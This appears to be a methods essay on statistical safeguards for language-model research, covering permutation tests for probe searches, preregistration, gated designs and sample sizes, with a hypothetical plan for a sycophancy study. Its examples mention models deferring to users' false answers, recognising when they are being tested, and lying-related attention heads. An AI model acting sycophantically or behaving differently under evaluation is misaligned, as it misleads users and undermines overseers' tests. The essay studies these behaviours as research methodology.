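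Selection can also distort comparisons between scores. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) trained probes to detect wrong medical answers at every second layer of four models, and reported whichever layer did best on the test set. They then applied the probe from that layer to questions from other exams, where the AUROC was lower by 0.12 and 0.21. Only the first score benefits from picking the layer, so selection explains part of each drop. That part is probably small, because a median of eight layers did about as well as the best one.

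### Shuffling the labels and repeating the search

Researchers could divide the threshold by the number of tests, which is the Bonferroni correction. For 17 layers each p-value would then have to be below 0.003. This is safe but wasteful when the layers are near-copies, and nobody knows beforehand how similar they are. A permutation test that covers the whole search avoids the problem:

1. List everything the search includes, such as layers, token positions, probe types and labels, along with the rule for picking the winner.
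2. Run the search on the real labels and record the best score.
3. Shuffle the labels, so that they no longer have any relation to the activations except by chance.
4. Repeat the entire search on the shuffled labels, training every probe again, and keep only the best score.
5. Repeat the previous two steps many times, for instance 1,000.
6. Compare the real best score with the distribution of best scores from the shuffled runs.

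If *B* is the number of shuffles, *A*ₒ the real best score and *A*ᵦ the best score in shuffle *b*, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : A_b \ge A_o\}}{B + 1}$$

Shuffling doesn't change the activations, so the layers are exactly as correlated in the shuffled runs as in the real one. This means researchers don't need to estimate the number of independent layers.

Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, used this test on a direction that separates true from false statements in Qwen2.5-1.5B, with 45 pairs of sentences such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet". The real search over 29 layers reached an AUROC of 0.938. In 200 shuffled runs, the best layer averaged 0.588, and 5% of the runs exceeded 0.664. An AUROC of 0.62 from the same search would therefore look positive when compared with 0.5, but it would not be good evidence of a truth direction. No shuffled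 run reached 0.938, so the p-value of the real result is 1/201, about 0.005, which is the lowest that 200 shuffles can give.

*Excess Separability* points out that retraining the probes after each shuffle of the labels captures the variation that comes from fitting them, which resampling only the test items would miss. For a linear probe with a least-squares fit, most of the computation does not involve the labels, so researchers can do it once per layer and reuse it. The paper estimates that 1,000 shuffles over 24 layers then take seconds on a laptop. Logistic probes don't allow this shortcut. Researchers who register a single number beforehand, as *Excess Separability* does, don't need to correct for layers.

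The permutation test applies only to the best result of a search. Researchers who want to report a list of findings can instead control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false findings on the list. Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, measured this rate for automated methods that use language models to search for behaviour patterns in other models, and found values from 0.4 to 0.95. They then used half of each method's queries for the search and the other half to test the candidates with new data, and applied a correction. This lowered the rate to around their target of 0.1, but the methods made 36% fewer true discoveries on average.

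### What the shuffle has to keep together

A shuffle should break the link between label and activations and leave everything else intact. Suppose the probe predicts whether a prompt contains the expert phrase. Each question appears once with the phrase and once without, so the researcher should choose at random, for each question, whether to swap its two labels, as Vicidomini did with true and false sentences. Shuffling across all prompts would create questions with two positive labels or none, which never occur in the real data.

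If the study asks each question in five wordings and labels the question as a whole, all five should receive the same shuffled label. Otherwise the test counts them as five separate pieces of evidence, the shuffled scores cluster too tightly around chance, and the real score looks more unusual than it is. The shuffled runs also have to use the same split into training and test questions as the real run. Within a run, every layer and token position should get the same shuffled labels, because a separate shuffle for each layer would remove the correlation between layers and make the test too strict.

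The shuffle may also have to preserve groupings that could produce a positive result on their own. If the phrase changes answers mostly on geography questions, a probe that recognises geography will predict the changes. Shuffling within each topic removes that advantage. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) applies this idea to attention heads. In Gemma-2-2B, 13 of the 15 heads that mattered most for sycophancy were also among the 15 that mattered most for lying. Some overlap would arise because important heads of every kind are concentrated in certain layers, so the researchers shuffled heads only within their own layer. The overlap remained significant in all eight models they tested this way.

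Repeated measurements of the same subject need similar care. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) compares how well different layers of a model predict brain activity. Its test randomly flips the sign of each participant's difference between two layers, which keeps each person's measurements together. The researchers corrected for testing 416 brain regions, but separately for each pair of layers, so the correction does not account for the number of pairs compared.

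Even a correct permutation test shows only that a probe beats chance. A probe that has picked up only the wording of the prompt passes easily, so researchers also need text baselines and control tasks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes harder cases, in which an effect is large compared with chance but no larger than in a network with random weights. A permutation test also accounts only for the search that the researchers list. Simmons and colleagues rejected corrected thresholds as a general solution partly because it is often unclear which choices contributed to a finding.

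### When a constant guess passes

A weak comparison can produce a success even when researchers write down their criteria first. *Verified Knowledge Extraction from Language Models* (2026) describes an attempt to read facts, such as a person's native language, from the activations of Qwen2.5-1.5B. An automatic check accepted a proposed fact only if a large database of known facts supported it through at least two independent routes, with the answer hidden. The check accepted 55 proposals for native language, and all were correct.

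The researchers later proposed "French" as every person's native language. The check accepted this guess 63 times, and it was correct in 88.9% of those cases. Proposing "United States" for everyone's citizenship passed 86 times and was correct in 66.3% of those cases. The method's perfect score for native language is still better than 88.9%, but most of it came from common answers often being right. Once the researchers included these guesses as comparisons, none of the six types of fact met the criteria they had set. They did find evidence of a smaller effect. After they excluded common answers, the method produced 696 accepted facts, compared with 32 when they used the wrong person's activations.

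The same project searched the model's weights for neurons that store programming idioms. All 13 idioms passed the criterion, which the researchers had again preregistered. But the criterion was unfair because it compared the best of about 396,000 neurons with the best of only 500 random directions. When the researchers drew as many random directions as there were neurons, the neurons did between 0.7 and 1.8 times as well as the random directions.

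A result can survive a wider comparison. *Borrowed Geometry* (2026) reports that the four attention heads whose removal did the most damage in a Gemma model also ranked high on a score for copying text. With the score and cutoff fixed, the permutation p-value was 0.0013. When the researchers used the best combination of three scores and three cutoffs for each shuffled run, the p-value rose about tenfold to 0.0133, still below the usual threshold of 0.05.

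### The prompt behind the probe

Researchers may not think to include some choices in the search. Noël studied one of these, the wording of the prompts used to derive a probe direction. The work concerns evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. Researchers usually average the activations on prompts that announce an evaluation, subtract the average for prompts that suggest ordinary use, and score how well the resulting direction separates other prompts of the two kinds. They have used this score to study whether larger models are more aware of being tested, and two groups reached opposite conclusions.

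Noël wrote six descriptions of an evaluation and six of ordinary use, combined them into 36 pairs, and put identical tasks inside each. For each pair, Noël calculated the correlation between the score and the logarithm of model size across four Qwen2.5 models. The correlations ranged from −0.99 to +0.94, with 21 positive and 15 negative, and both published results lay within that range. The same description of a supervised trial gave +0.94 when paired with an agent midway through a job, −0.02 with a production service, and −0.82 with a private chat.

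With four models, such correlations could easily be noise. Noël therefore recalculated the slopes on separate halves of the test items. The two sets of slopes had a correlation of 0.78, so the differences come largely from the wording. Two other model families also gave both positive and negative results, though the size of the wording effect varied widely. The 36 pairs were deliberately designed rather than sampled from what researchers would normally write, which limits how far the exact figures generalise.

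Adding more test items does little to fix this. Two directions calculated from the same pair of descriptions but on different items were almost identical (cosine similarity 0.9995), while directions from different pairs had a similarity of only 0.37. Differences between the models accounted for 0.8% of the variance in the score. Noël estimates that ranking models reliably would take about nine pairs of descriptions, assuming the models differ as much as the published scores suggest.

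In the expert-phrase study, a researcher looking for an "expertise direction" could contrast "I am an expert in this area" with no statement, with "I am a beginner", or with a claim of expertise in another field. These contrasts may produce quite different directions. A permutation test over layers would not account for the choice of contrast unless the researcher repeated the whole procedure for every contrast and kept the best result.

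Noël also describes making such a switch. The first version of the analysis counted the sign of a correlation as a stable property of the wording if it agreed across halves of the items at least 75% of the time. It agreed 70% of the time. Noël then changed the criterion to 90% agreement among the quarter of pairs with the steepest slopes, where agreement was 97.8%, and this reversed the conclusion. The final paper discloses the change, treats those figures as descriptive, and bases its conclusion on the reliability of the slopes, which had not changed.

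## Writing the plan and fixing it before the data

Readers know that Noël changed the criterion because the paper discloses it. A dated plan lets readers find such a change themselves, but only if the plan is specific enough for the change to contradict it. A plan such as "We will test whether claimed expertise increases sycophancy" is too vague, because almost any analysis would fit it.

### The choices a plan has to settle

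Vaccaro lists 31 choices open to researchers who run experiments on AI agents. Some are familiar from psychology, and others include the model version, the number of tokens a model may use, its memory of earlier trials, and how to treat refusals.

To show how much such choices matter, Vaccaro tested models for anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to move towards a number they have just seen. The test used every combination of nine models, three system prompts (general instructions placed before the conversation), three anchor distances, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers, for a total of 2,430 specifications. For each, Vaccaro computed an index that is zero when the anchor has no effect and positive when estimates move towards it. People typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. The models' scores ranged from strongly negative to above 1, so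 a researcher could have selected specifications that showed human-like anchoring, no anchoring or estimates moving away from the anchor.

Flexible analysis accounts for only part of this range. Of the six factors, researchers could change only the outlier rule after collecting the data. The other five define 1,215 different experiments, and anchoring may really be stronger in some models or on some questions. Vaccaro calls the simulation illustrative and does not claim to settle whether language models anchor.

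Proposals to preregister computational research predate this catalogue. *Preregistering NLP research* (2021) found that only four papers in the main archive of language-processing research mentioned preregistration, and drafted questions for researchers to answer before a study. In *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023) proposed registering twice, once before training a model and again before opening the test data.

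Vaccaro's template adds fields for experiments on AI agents. Researchers who want to show that a result holds across several models or prompts must list all of them beforehand and report every result. Researchers may adapt a study to its pilot data if they wrote the rule in advance, such as switching to harder questions if accuracy exceeds 90%.

Horton and colleagues (2023), whom Vaccaro quotes, object that preregistration has little benefit when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that low cost makes a plan more necessary, because researchers can more easily search for a favourable specification. Readers can rerun a cheap experiment too, but they would be rerunning the specification the researchers chose to publish.

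A plan can also be too long. Data Colada, a research methods blog, argues that a preregistration should contain only what helps readers separate confirmatory from exploratory analyses. Language-model experiments need more detail than fits on a page, so a sensible compromise is a one-page plan with the full prompts, question list and code attached.

### Field by field

The claim should be one sentence that the data could contradict. If it is vague, researchers can switch from a claim about the model's behaviour to one about its representations after a null result. The behavioural endpoint defines what researchers will count to test the claim. In the expert-phrase study, "gives in" could mean that the model repeats the user's false answer or that it gives any wrong answer. Researchers who have already seen the replies can pick whichever definition shows a larger difference between the two conditions.

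The model field needs an exact version. For a commercial model, this means a dated snapshot and the date of access, because providers may change a model without changing its name. For an open model, it means the checkpoint's hash (a fingerprint of the file) and any quantisation (storing the weights at lower precision). The version can affect the results. In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) asked models whether 100 peer reviews from 2020 were written by people or by AI. Public chatbots didn't exist yet, so "AI" was presumably always wrong. With a prompt that presented polished or generic wording as a sign of AI, GPT 5.1 Chat labelled 8% of the reviews "AI" and GPT 5.2 Chat labelled none.

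The same experiment shows why researchers should register prompts verbatim, including how many items go into each request. Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled none of the reviews "AI" when it received them one at a time, but 11% to 13% when it received them in batches of ten. A plan worded only as "we will ask the model to classify each review" would allow either method, and therefore either result.

Sampling settings determine how much repeated replies vary and how many independent observations a study has. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) left every model at its provider's default settings, as ordinary users do. At those settings, GPT-5.6 Sol's final replies were identical in 23.3% of pairs from the same experimental cell. Counting every repeat as new evidence would overstate the sample size, so researchers should register the number of replies per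 prompt and how the analysis will combine them.

The plan needs a rule for retrying requests, because researchers who retry only the requests that gave disappointing outputs will shift the result. Thomas and colleagues reran each request that gave an invalid output once, with identical settings, and dropped it if the second output was also invalid.

Dropping refusals from the analysis can create an apparent effect. Suppose the model gives in on 220 of 1,100 questions in both conditions, but refuses to answer another 200 only when the user claims expertise. If refusals count as not giving in, the rate is 20% in both conditions. If the researcher drops them, the rate when the user claims expertise becomes 220 out of 900, or 24.4%.

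*IatroBench* (2026), a benchmark of clinical omission, departed from its plan on a similar point. The plan excluded empty outputs and averaged scores within each scenario. The researchers instead analysed individual responses and gave GPT-5.2's empty outputs a score of 4. The hypothesis required a median above 0.5. They report that under the registered rules, five of the six models pass and GPT-5.2 does not (p = 0.08).

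Parsing rules turn replies into data, and researchers can check them before they know any result. In *Principled Under Pressure*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) studied whether models act against their own moral judgments. Before reaching any verdict, he compared his parser with two language-model judges on 200 real replies from each set of runs, chosen to include many that were hard to parse. In the main set, the parser agreed with the judges on at least 99% of replies. It left refusals and hedged replies unclassified.

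When replies are too varied for a parser, researchers often use another language model to grade them. They should register the grader's version and prompt, since a stricter or more lenient grader can change the result. "Door-in-the-Face Requests" used two graders per model, neither from the tested model's developer, and hid the experimental condition from them. Hiding the condition matters especially in the expert-phrase study, because a grader that reads the user's claim of expertise might itself defer to it.

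The plan should also include exclusion rules. Researchers should drop a question if its reference answer is wrong, but if they look for faulty questions only after a null result, they will tend to find them among those that went against their hypothesis.

Even the choice of test can determine whether a result is statistically significant. Suppose a model answers 1,100 questions with and without the phrase. It gives in only with the phrase on 60 questions, and only without it on 40. An exact McNemar test, which uses only the questions where the model's behaviour changed, gives a p-value of 0.057 if two-sided and 0.028 if one-sided. A test that ignores the pairing gives about 0.29.

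The smallest effect of interest is the smallest difference the researchers would consider important. Without it, researchers can report a trivial difference from a very large study as a success, and nobody can tell what a null result has ruled out. The next section discusses how to choose this number.

Pilot history covers every prompt, model and outcome that the researchers tried beforehand, and it can grow quickly. In an example from Wharton Generative AI Labs' *prompting research itself*, a researcher asks an AI system to invent five ways of creating scarcity in an experiment, pilot them, and report which avoid floor and ceiling effects. This is a reasonable way to design a study, but readers need to know about the discarded versions.

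If a researcher pilots 15 wordings of the expert phrase, one may look significant by chance. Registering that wording and rerunning it on the same questions would confirm nothing, because greedy decoding would reproduce almost the same answers. The registered study therefore needs questions that no pilot used.

### Registering for a model that does not exist yet

Researchers can test an available model as often as they like before registering a plan. Thomas and colleagues therefore propose that researchers develop their prompts on current models, register the complete analysis and the rules for which future models are eligible, and then run the confirmatory analysis on the first eligible model released afterwards. The rules must be precise enough for an outsider to decide whether a new release qualifies.

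The researchers evaluated the protocol on two tasks in which the effect was absent by design. In one, models classified peer reviews. In the other, models compared 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and judged which day had fewer calories. No intervention had taken place, so they should choose the second day about half the time. The researchers ran 11 configurations, which differed in prompt wording, sampling settings and batching, on 20 models from four companies. They counted a configuration as a successful hack if the model labelled at least 3% of reviews "AI" or chose the second day at least 53% of the time.

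| Task | Successful hacks | Failed on the next model | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews | 23 | 17 (73.9%) | 53.5% to 87.5% |
| Food diaries | 44 | 32 (72.7%) | 58.2% to 83.7% |

When the researchers simulated someone who deliberately registered the most promising configuration, at least 60% of hacks still failed. They also resampled the diaries to create real effects of known size. A run on the next model detected these effects about as often as a second run on the same model.

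These rates look less impressive when compared with the share of all configurations that crossed the threshold. In the diary task, 44 of the 184 valid results in the published table crossed it (24%), and hacks succeeded again on the next model in 12 of 44 cases (27%). So choosing a configuration because it had worked before gave almost no advantage, which is what the protocol should achieve. Some advantage remained in the review task, where 12% of all results crossed the threshold but 26% of hacks succeeded again. The protocol can't make up for a lenient threshold. A model that guessed at random would reach 53% on 100 diary pairs about 31% of the time, and Thomas and colleagues note that a conventional 5% test would require 59%.

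They also followed their protocol. They registered the study on 25 March 2026, and the first eligible model, Grok 4.20, appeared six days later. Six of the seven configurations that had hacked the previous model failed on Grok 4.20. All seven came from GPT 5.4, which a footnote discloses was not on the registered list of pilot models. This doesn't seem to have made the result stronger, because GPT 5.3 Chat, the model before it, had five successful hacks, and all five failed on Grok 4.20 according to the published figures. Either way, the evidence is a handful of related cases from one change of model.

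A researcher who registered on a random day in the study period would have waited 14.5 days on average for the next model, with a median of 10.3 days. Those figures cover commercial models from four companies. Researchers who may later capture activations need open models, and might have to wait longer.

If an effect disappears in the next model, it may have been an artefact of the prompt, or the new model may really behave differently. The protocol therefore suits claims about language models in general and is no use for a claim about one fixed model. Someone who wants to know whether Gemma-2-9B defers to experts has to test that model, and the best available substitute for a new model is a set of questions that nobody has yet run on Gemma-2-9B.

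### What hashes, commits, registries and signatures prove

Experiments on language models can be so quick that a date alone doesn't show whether the plan came before the results. *LuthorSQL* (2026) reports a tuning round registered at 18:54 with a first result at 18:57. The researchers note that they recorded these times themselves, and that two items entered their repository together with the results. They intend to use an external registry in future.

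| Method | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| File hash | Two copies of the plan are identical | When the researchers wrote the plan |
| Commit in the researchers' own repository | The order of events according to their own records | Whether the dates are genuine |
| Public registry | An outside organisation held this text at the recorded time | Whether the researchers had already run the study, or registered other plans |
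| External signature on the hash | This exact file existed by the stated time | The same two questions |

A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file into a short string that changes if anyone alters a single character of the file. *ContextEcho* (2026) publishes hashes for 15 planning documents and explains that they show only that a document hasn't changed since it was hashed. The dates written in the documents are the evidence that the plans came before the data. The anonymised versions of six documents fail the hash check only because a placeholder replaced the author line.

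*Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression* (2026) treats the timestamp on a git commit, a saved version of the files, as immutable. But git takes the date from the researcher's own computer, and the researcher can set it by hand or rewrite the history. The same project designed an automatic check to block publication without an earlier plan, but later found that nobody had connected it. In *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026), the analysis stops if any registered script has changed. This guards against accidental changes, but the plan's date still depends on a private repository.

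Public registries are stronger because someone else keeps the record. But researchers have to wait until the registration is complete before they access the data. One of the five registrations in *Stand-In Effects and Pooling Amplification* (2026) was approved on the Open Science Framework only after the researchers had done so. Researchers could also register several plans privately and reveal only the one that succeeded, though Thomas and colleagues note that AsPredicted flags near-duplicates and that the Open Science Framework eventually makes registrations public.

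*Does the way we write a theory change the program* (Panossian, 2026) tested whether the format of a written theory affects the programs that language models build from it. Panossian sealed the plan under RFC 3161, a standard by which an outside service signs a file's hash together with the time, and added three commitments through a second service, OpenTimestamps. Panossian then assigned the two formats using random bits from a public beacon run by NIST, the American standards agency. Those bits did not exist when Panossian sealed the plan, so nobody could have chosen a favourable assignment. Neither hypothesis met its criteria, and the paper reprints the sealed plan unaltered, including three statements that had since become false.

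A timestamp cannot prove that researchers had not already run the experiment in private. Vaccaro's template therefore asks them to attest that data collection has not begun. They could lie, but a false statement on the record is riskier for them than an omission. For most studies, a public registration that includes the hash of the attached files is enough.

### Amendments and deviations

An amendment changes the plan before the relevant data are collected, while a deviation departs from the plan afterwards or without notice. *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026) reports both. Before collecting confirmatory data, the researchers amended the plan to use seven models instead of five and to change the main predictor. During the analysis they deviated from the plan, for instance by running a statistical sampler for longer than registered because it had not met their convergence criterion.

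Reblitz-Richardson made six analysis decisions after collecting model data and calls them amendments, but by the definition above they are deviations. He recorded four before running the computations they affected, which makes them much less worrying than changes made after the result has been calculated. For the other two, he reports the verdict under both choices.

Each change to the plan should have a date, a reason and a note of which data and results the researchers had already seen. The old version should stay available. The AEA RCT Registry (2026), which the American Economic Association runs for randomised trials, displays the old and new wording of each changed field side by side. One entry from August 2026 shows that the researchers added human raters to their description of a primary outcome.

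### A one-page plan for the expert-phrase study

The plan below and its pilot are hypothetical. An attached archive would contain the full question list, code and software versions, and the registration would include the archive's hash.

| Field | Registered text |
|---|---|
| Claim | Adding "I am an expert in this area" to a user's message raises the rate at which Gemma-2-9B-it gives in to a false answer. |
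| Behavioural endpoint | The share of eligible questions on which the model chooses the user's false option. A question is eligible if the model answers it correctly when the user gives no opinion. |
| Model | Gemma-2-9B-it at the checkpoint hash in the archive, in bfloat16 precision, without further quantisation. |
| Questions | The first 1,100 eligible questions in the archived random order. Each has four options, and each appears in both conditions. |
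| Prompts | Control: the question and options, then "I think the answer is [false option]. Reply with one letter." Expert: the same text with "I am an expert in this area." before "I think". No system prompt, and one question per request. The archive fixes the false option for each question. |
| Sampling | Greedy decoding, one reply per prompt, at most five tokens. |
| Retries | Only after a technical crash, with identical settings. |
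| Parsing and refusals | The archived script accepts a single option letter. Any other reply, including a refusal, counts as not giving in. The paper will give the number of such replies in each condition. |
| Grader model | None. |
| Exclusions | None once the run has started. |
| Test | Two-sided exact McNemar test at the 0.05 level. The result supports the claim if p is below 0.05 and the rate is higher with the phrase. |
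| Smallest effect of interest | An increase of 5 percentage points. |
| Pilot history | Four wordings of the phrase, tried on 200 other questions with this model. The researchers kept the shortest. They have not run the model on any question in the archive. |
| Next stage | Activation capture only if the result supports the claim. Any probe after a null is exploratory and cannot support the claim. |
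| Wording for a null | "The expert phrase did not significantly raise the rate at which Gemma-2-9B-it gave in to false answers. The difference was [x] percentage points (95% interval [a] to [b])." If *b* is below 5, add: "The interval excludes an increase of 5 points or more." Otherwise add: "An increase of 5 points or more remains possible." |

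## Setting the gates, thresholds and sample sizes

The plan for the expert-phrase study allows activation capture only if the behavioural result supports the claim. Researchers can rely on that result only if the scoring works and the model can do the task, so the behavioural gate usually comes late in a series.

### From a signed plan to activation capture

Researchers sign the plan before any data exist. They check the scoring next, because they can't judge how hard a task is with a parser that misreads replies. Then they check the task's difficulty and the model's competence before testing for the effect. The table shows how the expert-phrase study might do this, using pilot questions for everything except the registered test. If all five gates pass, the researchers then capture activations.

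| Gate | Criterion | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Plan signed | A public registry holds the final plan, and the model and files match its hashes. | Nothing runs. |
| Scoring valid | The parser agrees with a human reader on at least 98% of 200 replies. | Repair the parser and check it on new replies. |
| Difficulty | Without the phrase, the model gives in on 10% to 70% of the questions it knows. | Change the questions. |
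| Competence | The model answers at least 70% of 100 questions correctly when the user gives no opinion. | Use easier questions or another model. |
| Behavioural effect | The registered test supports the claim. | The confirmatory study ends. |

Checking that a model knows the answers doesn't show whether the test is difficult enough. A model may know nearly every answer and almost never give in. The rate of giving in is then close to zero with or without the phrase, so the study has little chance of finding a difference between wordings.

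The scoring, difficulty and competence gates test the instrument. If one fails, researchers may repair the instrument and try again, as long as the check never compares the two conditions. Without that comparison, they can't choose a repair because it favours the hypothesis. They may not retry the effect gate, because each new attempt adds another chance of a false positive.

In *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer*, Shan (2026) set out to test whether a model's internal representation of an operation, such as moving to the next item in a sequence, carries over from numbers to letters. Shan first ran a capability gate on a small Qwen model, which passed, with nine of ten task families meeting the criterion. Shan then screened a larger Qwen model on the actual tasks. Only 11 of 36 behavioural cells met the strict criterion, so Shan did not run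 the planned blinded causal stage and designed a new experiment with different eligibility rules. The capability gate had shown that the tasks were feasible for the small model, but the causal stage depended on the larger one.

Researchers may have to repeat a gate if they test for the effect before they finish checking the instrument. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026) studied how removing a model's refusals changes its decisions about stocks. The plan allowed a run on a second stock index only if the first run showed an effect. The first run did, but the researchers later discarded one model's data because of a prompt-formatting error. They collected the data again and found a difference of 14.3 percentage points, so the decision to use the second index stood.

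A gate also needs an unambiguous criterion. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) describes an experiment that never ran. The planning program blocked it because a preliminary check found no usable cells in any of six combinations of model family and measurement horizon. The researchers noticed that part of the experiment could go ahead if they applied the gate to the first horizon alone, but they ruled this out because they would have been choosing the horizon after seeing which one passed.

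### Three ways to handle the activations

The simplest design is to save activations only after the result has passed the effect gate, so that a null result leaves none to search. This requires a second run, which adds little work for an open model because researchers can keep the weights and repeat the prompts. If the replies were sampled at random, researchers can feed the saved text back through the model to recompute its activations. Different hardware or software may change the values slightly.

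Researchers can instead capture the activations during the behavioural run and seal them. This makes sense when they might lose access to the model, for example because the company hosting it may withdraw it, or when the run is too expensive to repeat. Storage is rarely an obstacle. Gemma-2-9B has 42 layers and vectors of 3,584 numbers, so the last-token vectors from all layers take about 0.3 MB per prompt at 16-bit precision, or 0.7 GB for the 2,200 prompts in the plan.

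A seal needs safeguards beyond a promise not to look. The researchers could encrypt the files, register their hash and give the key to someone outside the analysis team. *Don't Forget the Psychology in Analyses of Psychological Data* cites a guide to involving this kind of independent analyst. The plan should also specify who may open the files, and whether the researchers will delete them after a null result or open them for exploratory work. *Before the Choice*, a study of Gemma, kept a record of every access to its sealed data and treated the test set as used up after one reading.

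*Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026) used a looser arrangement, in which the researchers committed the decision rules to their repository before they read the results. They committed the rules for one series 18 seconds before the run began, and drafted the rules for an earlier series while the run was under way. This is acceptable if nobody had looked at the results, but readers have only the researchers' word for that.

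The third design is to capture data freely and label everything exploratory. It suits early work, when nobody yet knows which internal measurement would test an idea. *Not One Belief* (2026), a study of how persuasion affects a model's confidence, ended up in this position. Its pilot plan predicted that the model's stated confidence would rise under persuasion, but it fell by 0.17. The plan also predicted that a probe would forecast correctness better than stated confidence did, but the advantage was only 0.06, with an interval that included zero. Under a rule fixed in advance, the researchers continued with no surviving hypothesis. They labelled everything exploratory except two later preregistered studies.

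The weakness of free capture is that the same activations can be tested repeatedly. *Dataset decay and the problem of sequential analyses on open datasets* describes this problem for shared scientific data. Each analysis may look legitimate by itself, but false positives eventually appear if nobody corrects for the earlier analyses. A team that repeatedly tests its own saved activations can produce false positives much faster.

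Waiting is probably the best default for an open model, because a second run takes few resources and sealing requires someone to guard the seal. Sealing is better when it may be impossible to use the same model again or repeat the run.

### Testing in a fixed order

In the earlier example, a researcher who turned to a probe after a failed behavioural test had a 9.75% chance of at least one false positive. With the gate, the researcher tests the probe only if the behavioural test succeeds. Both tests can then use the full 5% threshold while the chance of any false claim stays at or below 5%.

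Suppose the researchers list their null hypotheses in a fixed order, test each at 5%, and stop at the first one they fail to reject. The proof takes three steps:

1. A false claim means rejecting a null hypothesis that is true. If none on the list is true, no false claim is possible.
2. Otherwise, let *H*ₖ be the earliest true null hypothesis on the list. Any other true null hypothesis comes later, so the researchers can reach it only after rejecting *H*ₖ.
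3. Every false claim therefore requires them to reject *H*ₖ, which happens with a probability of at most 5%.

$$P(\text{any false claim}) \le P(p_k \le 0.05) \le 0.05$$

The proof requires a valid p-value at each step but doesn't require the tests to be independent, so the probe may use the same prompts as the behavioural test. If the probe test searches several layers, its p-value has to account for the whole search. *Testing for a treatment effect in a selected subgroup* derives the same guarantee for a treatment tested at successively lower levels of a biomarker.

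*Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), guidance from the US drug regulator, the FDA, calls this the fixed-sequence method and gives an example of its drawback. If the first test has a p-value of 0.59 and the second 0.001, the second result does not count as statistically significant. The FDA explains that ignoring the first failure would bring back the problem of having multiple chances at a significant result.

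*The Contribution of Bayesian Methods in Solving the Paradoxes* objects that whether an outcome counts as significant then depends on its place in the list, and that researchers learn nothing from the outcomes below a failure. The order does matter, but researchers can still report the later results as exploratory. They can also avoid the problem by dividing the 5% among the tests in advance. In the FDA example, a threshold of 2.5% for each test would have made the second result significant.

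A researcher who cares about the encoding claim for its own sake could register the behavioural test at a 4% significance level and the probe at 1%, and run both regardless of the results. The behavioural test would need about 7% more responses to keep the same power. A probe result with a p-value of 0.001 would support the encoding claim even if the behavioural test was not significant, but it couldn't support the claim about behaviour.

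A series of gates also increases the risk of missing a real effect. If a behavioural test and a probe test are independent and each has 80% power, both succeed only 64% of the time when both effects exist. Raising that to 80% takes about 89% power in each test, which means collecting roughly 31% more responses in the behavioural test.

### How many responses a gate needs

The number of responses needed depends mainly on the smallest effect of interest, which the plan set at 5 percentage points. Researchers should choose this threshold by asking how large a difference would matter and comparing it with known effects. The effects of claimed expertise that Seo and colleagues and Wang and colleagues found were all below 5 points, so a 5-point threshold treats them as negligible. A company with millions of users might reasonably choose a smaller threshold.

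A pilot can't supply the number. With 200 questions per condition and a rate near 20%, the 95% interval for the difference is about 8 points either side of the estimate, so the pilot can't distinguish no effect from an effect of 5 points. Researchers should also avoid a gate that requires the estimate to reach 5 points, because if the true effect is exactly 5 points, the estimate will fall short about half the time, however many questions they use.

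For two rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ with average *p̄*, a two-sided test at the 5% threshold has 80% power with about this many independent responses in each condition:

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

Detecting a rise from 20% to 30% takes about 294 responses per condition. Detecting half that rise, from 20% to 25%, takes nearly four times as many (the 1,100 given earlier).

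Repeated replies to one prompt are not independent. A model that gives in once on a question will probably give in on it again, and the intraclass correlation ρ measures how strongly such replies resemble each other. It is 0 if replies to the same prompt are no more alike than replies to different prompts, and 1 if they are always the same. With *m* samples per prompt, the required number of responses grows by the factor

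$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

With ten samples per prompt and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 3.7, and the 294 responses become about 1,090.

| Samples per prompt | Prompts per condition | Responses per condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 294 | 294 |
| 5 | 130 | 650 |
| 10 | 109 | 1,090 |
| 50 | 93 | 4,650 |

At this correlation, the study needs at least 89 prompts, however many replies are sampled from each. One reply to each of 294 prompts requires the fewest replies in total, so it is the best option if prompts are easy to write. Using the same prompts in both conditions usually lowers these figures, but the prompt must still be the unit of analysis. *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* acknowledged in its plan that ordinary confidence intervals on 60 games would be too narrow, because the games included repeated runs of the same items.

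Instrument gates also need an adequate sample size. Suppose a competence gate has 16 items and requires 70%, which means 12 correct answers. A model whose true accuracy is 80% fails it about one time in five, and a model whose true accuracy is 60% passes about one time in six. With 100 items and the same threshold, the 80% model fails less than 1% of the time and the 60% model passes between 2% and 3% of the time.

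Requiring a candidate to pass several small gates makes this worse. In the redesigned experiment, Shan admitted a candidate only if the model got at least 14 of 16 answers exactly right in each of four groups. If each answer independently had a 90% chance of being right, the model would pass one group 79% of the time and all four only 39% of the time. Some of the difference in eligible candidates, from 12 in one half of the data to 6 in the other, may therefore be due to chance.

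### Looking at the data early

The 5% threshold is valid only if researchers test once, at a sample size they fixed beforehand. But they may check after every 200 questions and stop when the result becomes significant. Spotify puts the false positive rate at around 14% for five checks at a 5% threshold. That is lower than the 23% for five independent tests because successive checks share most of their data.

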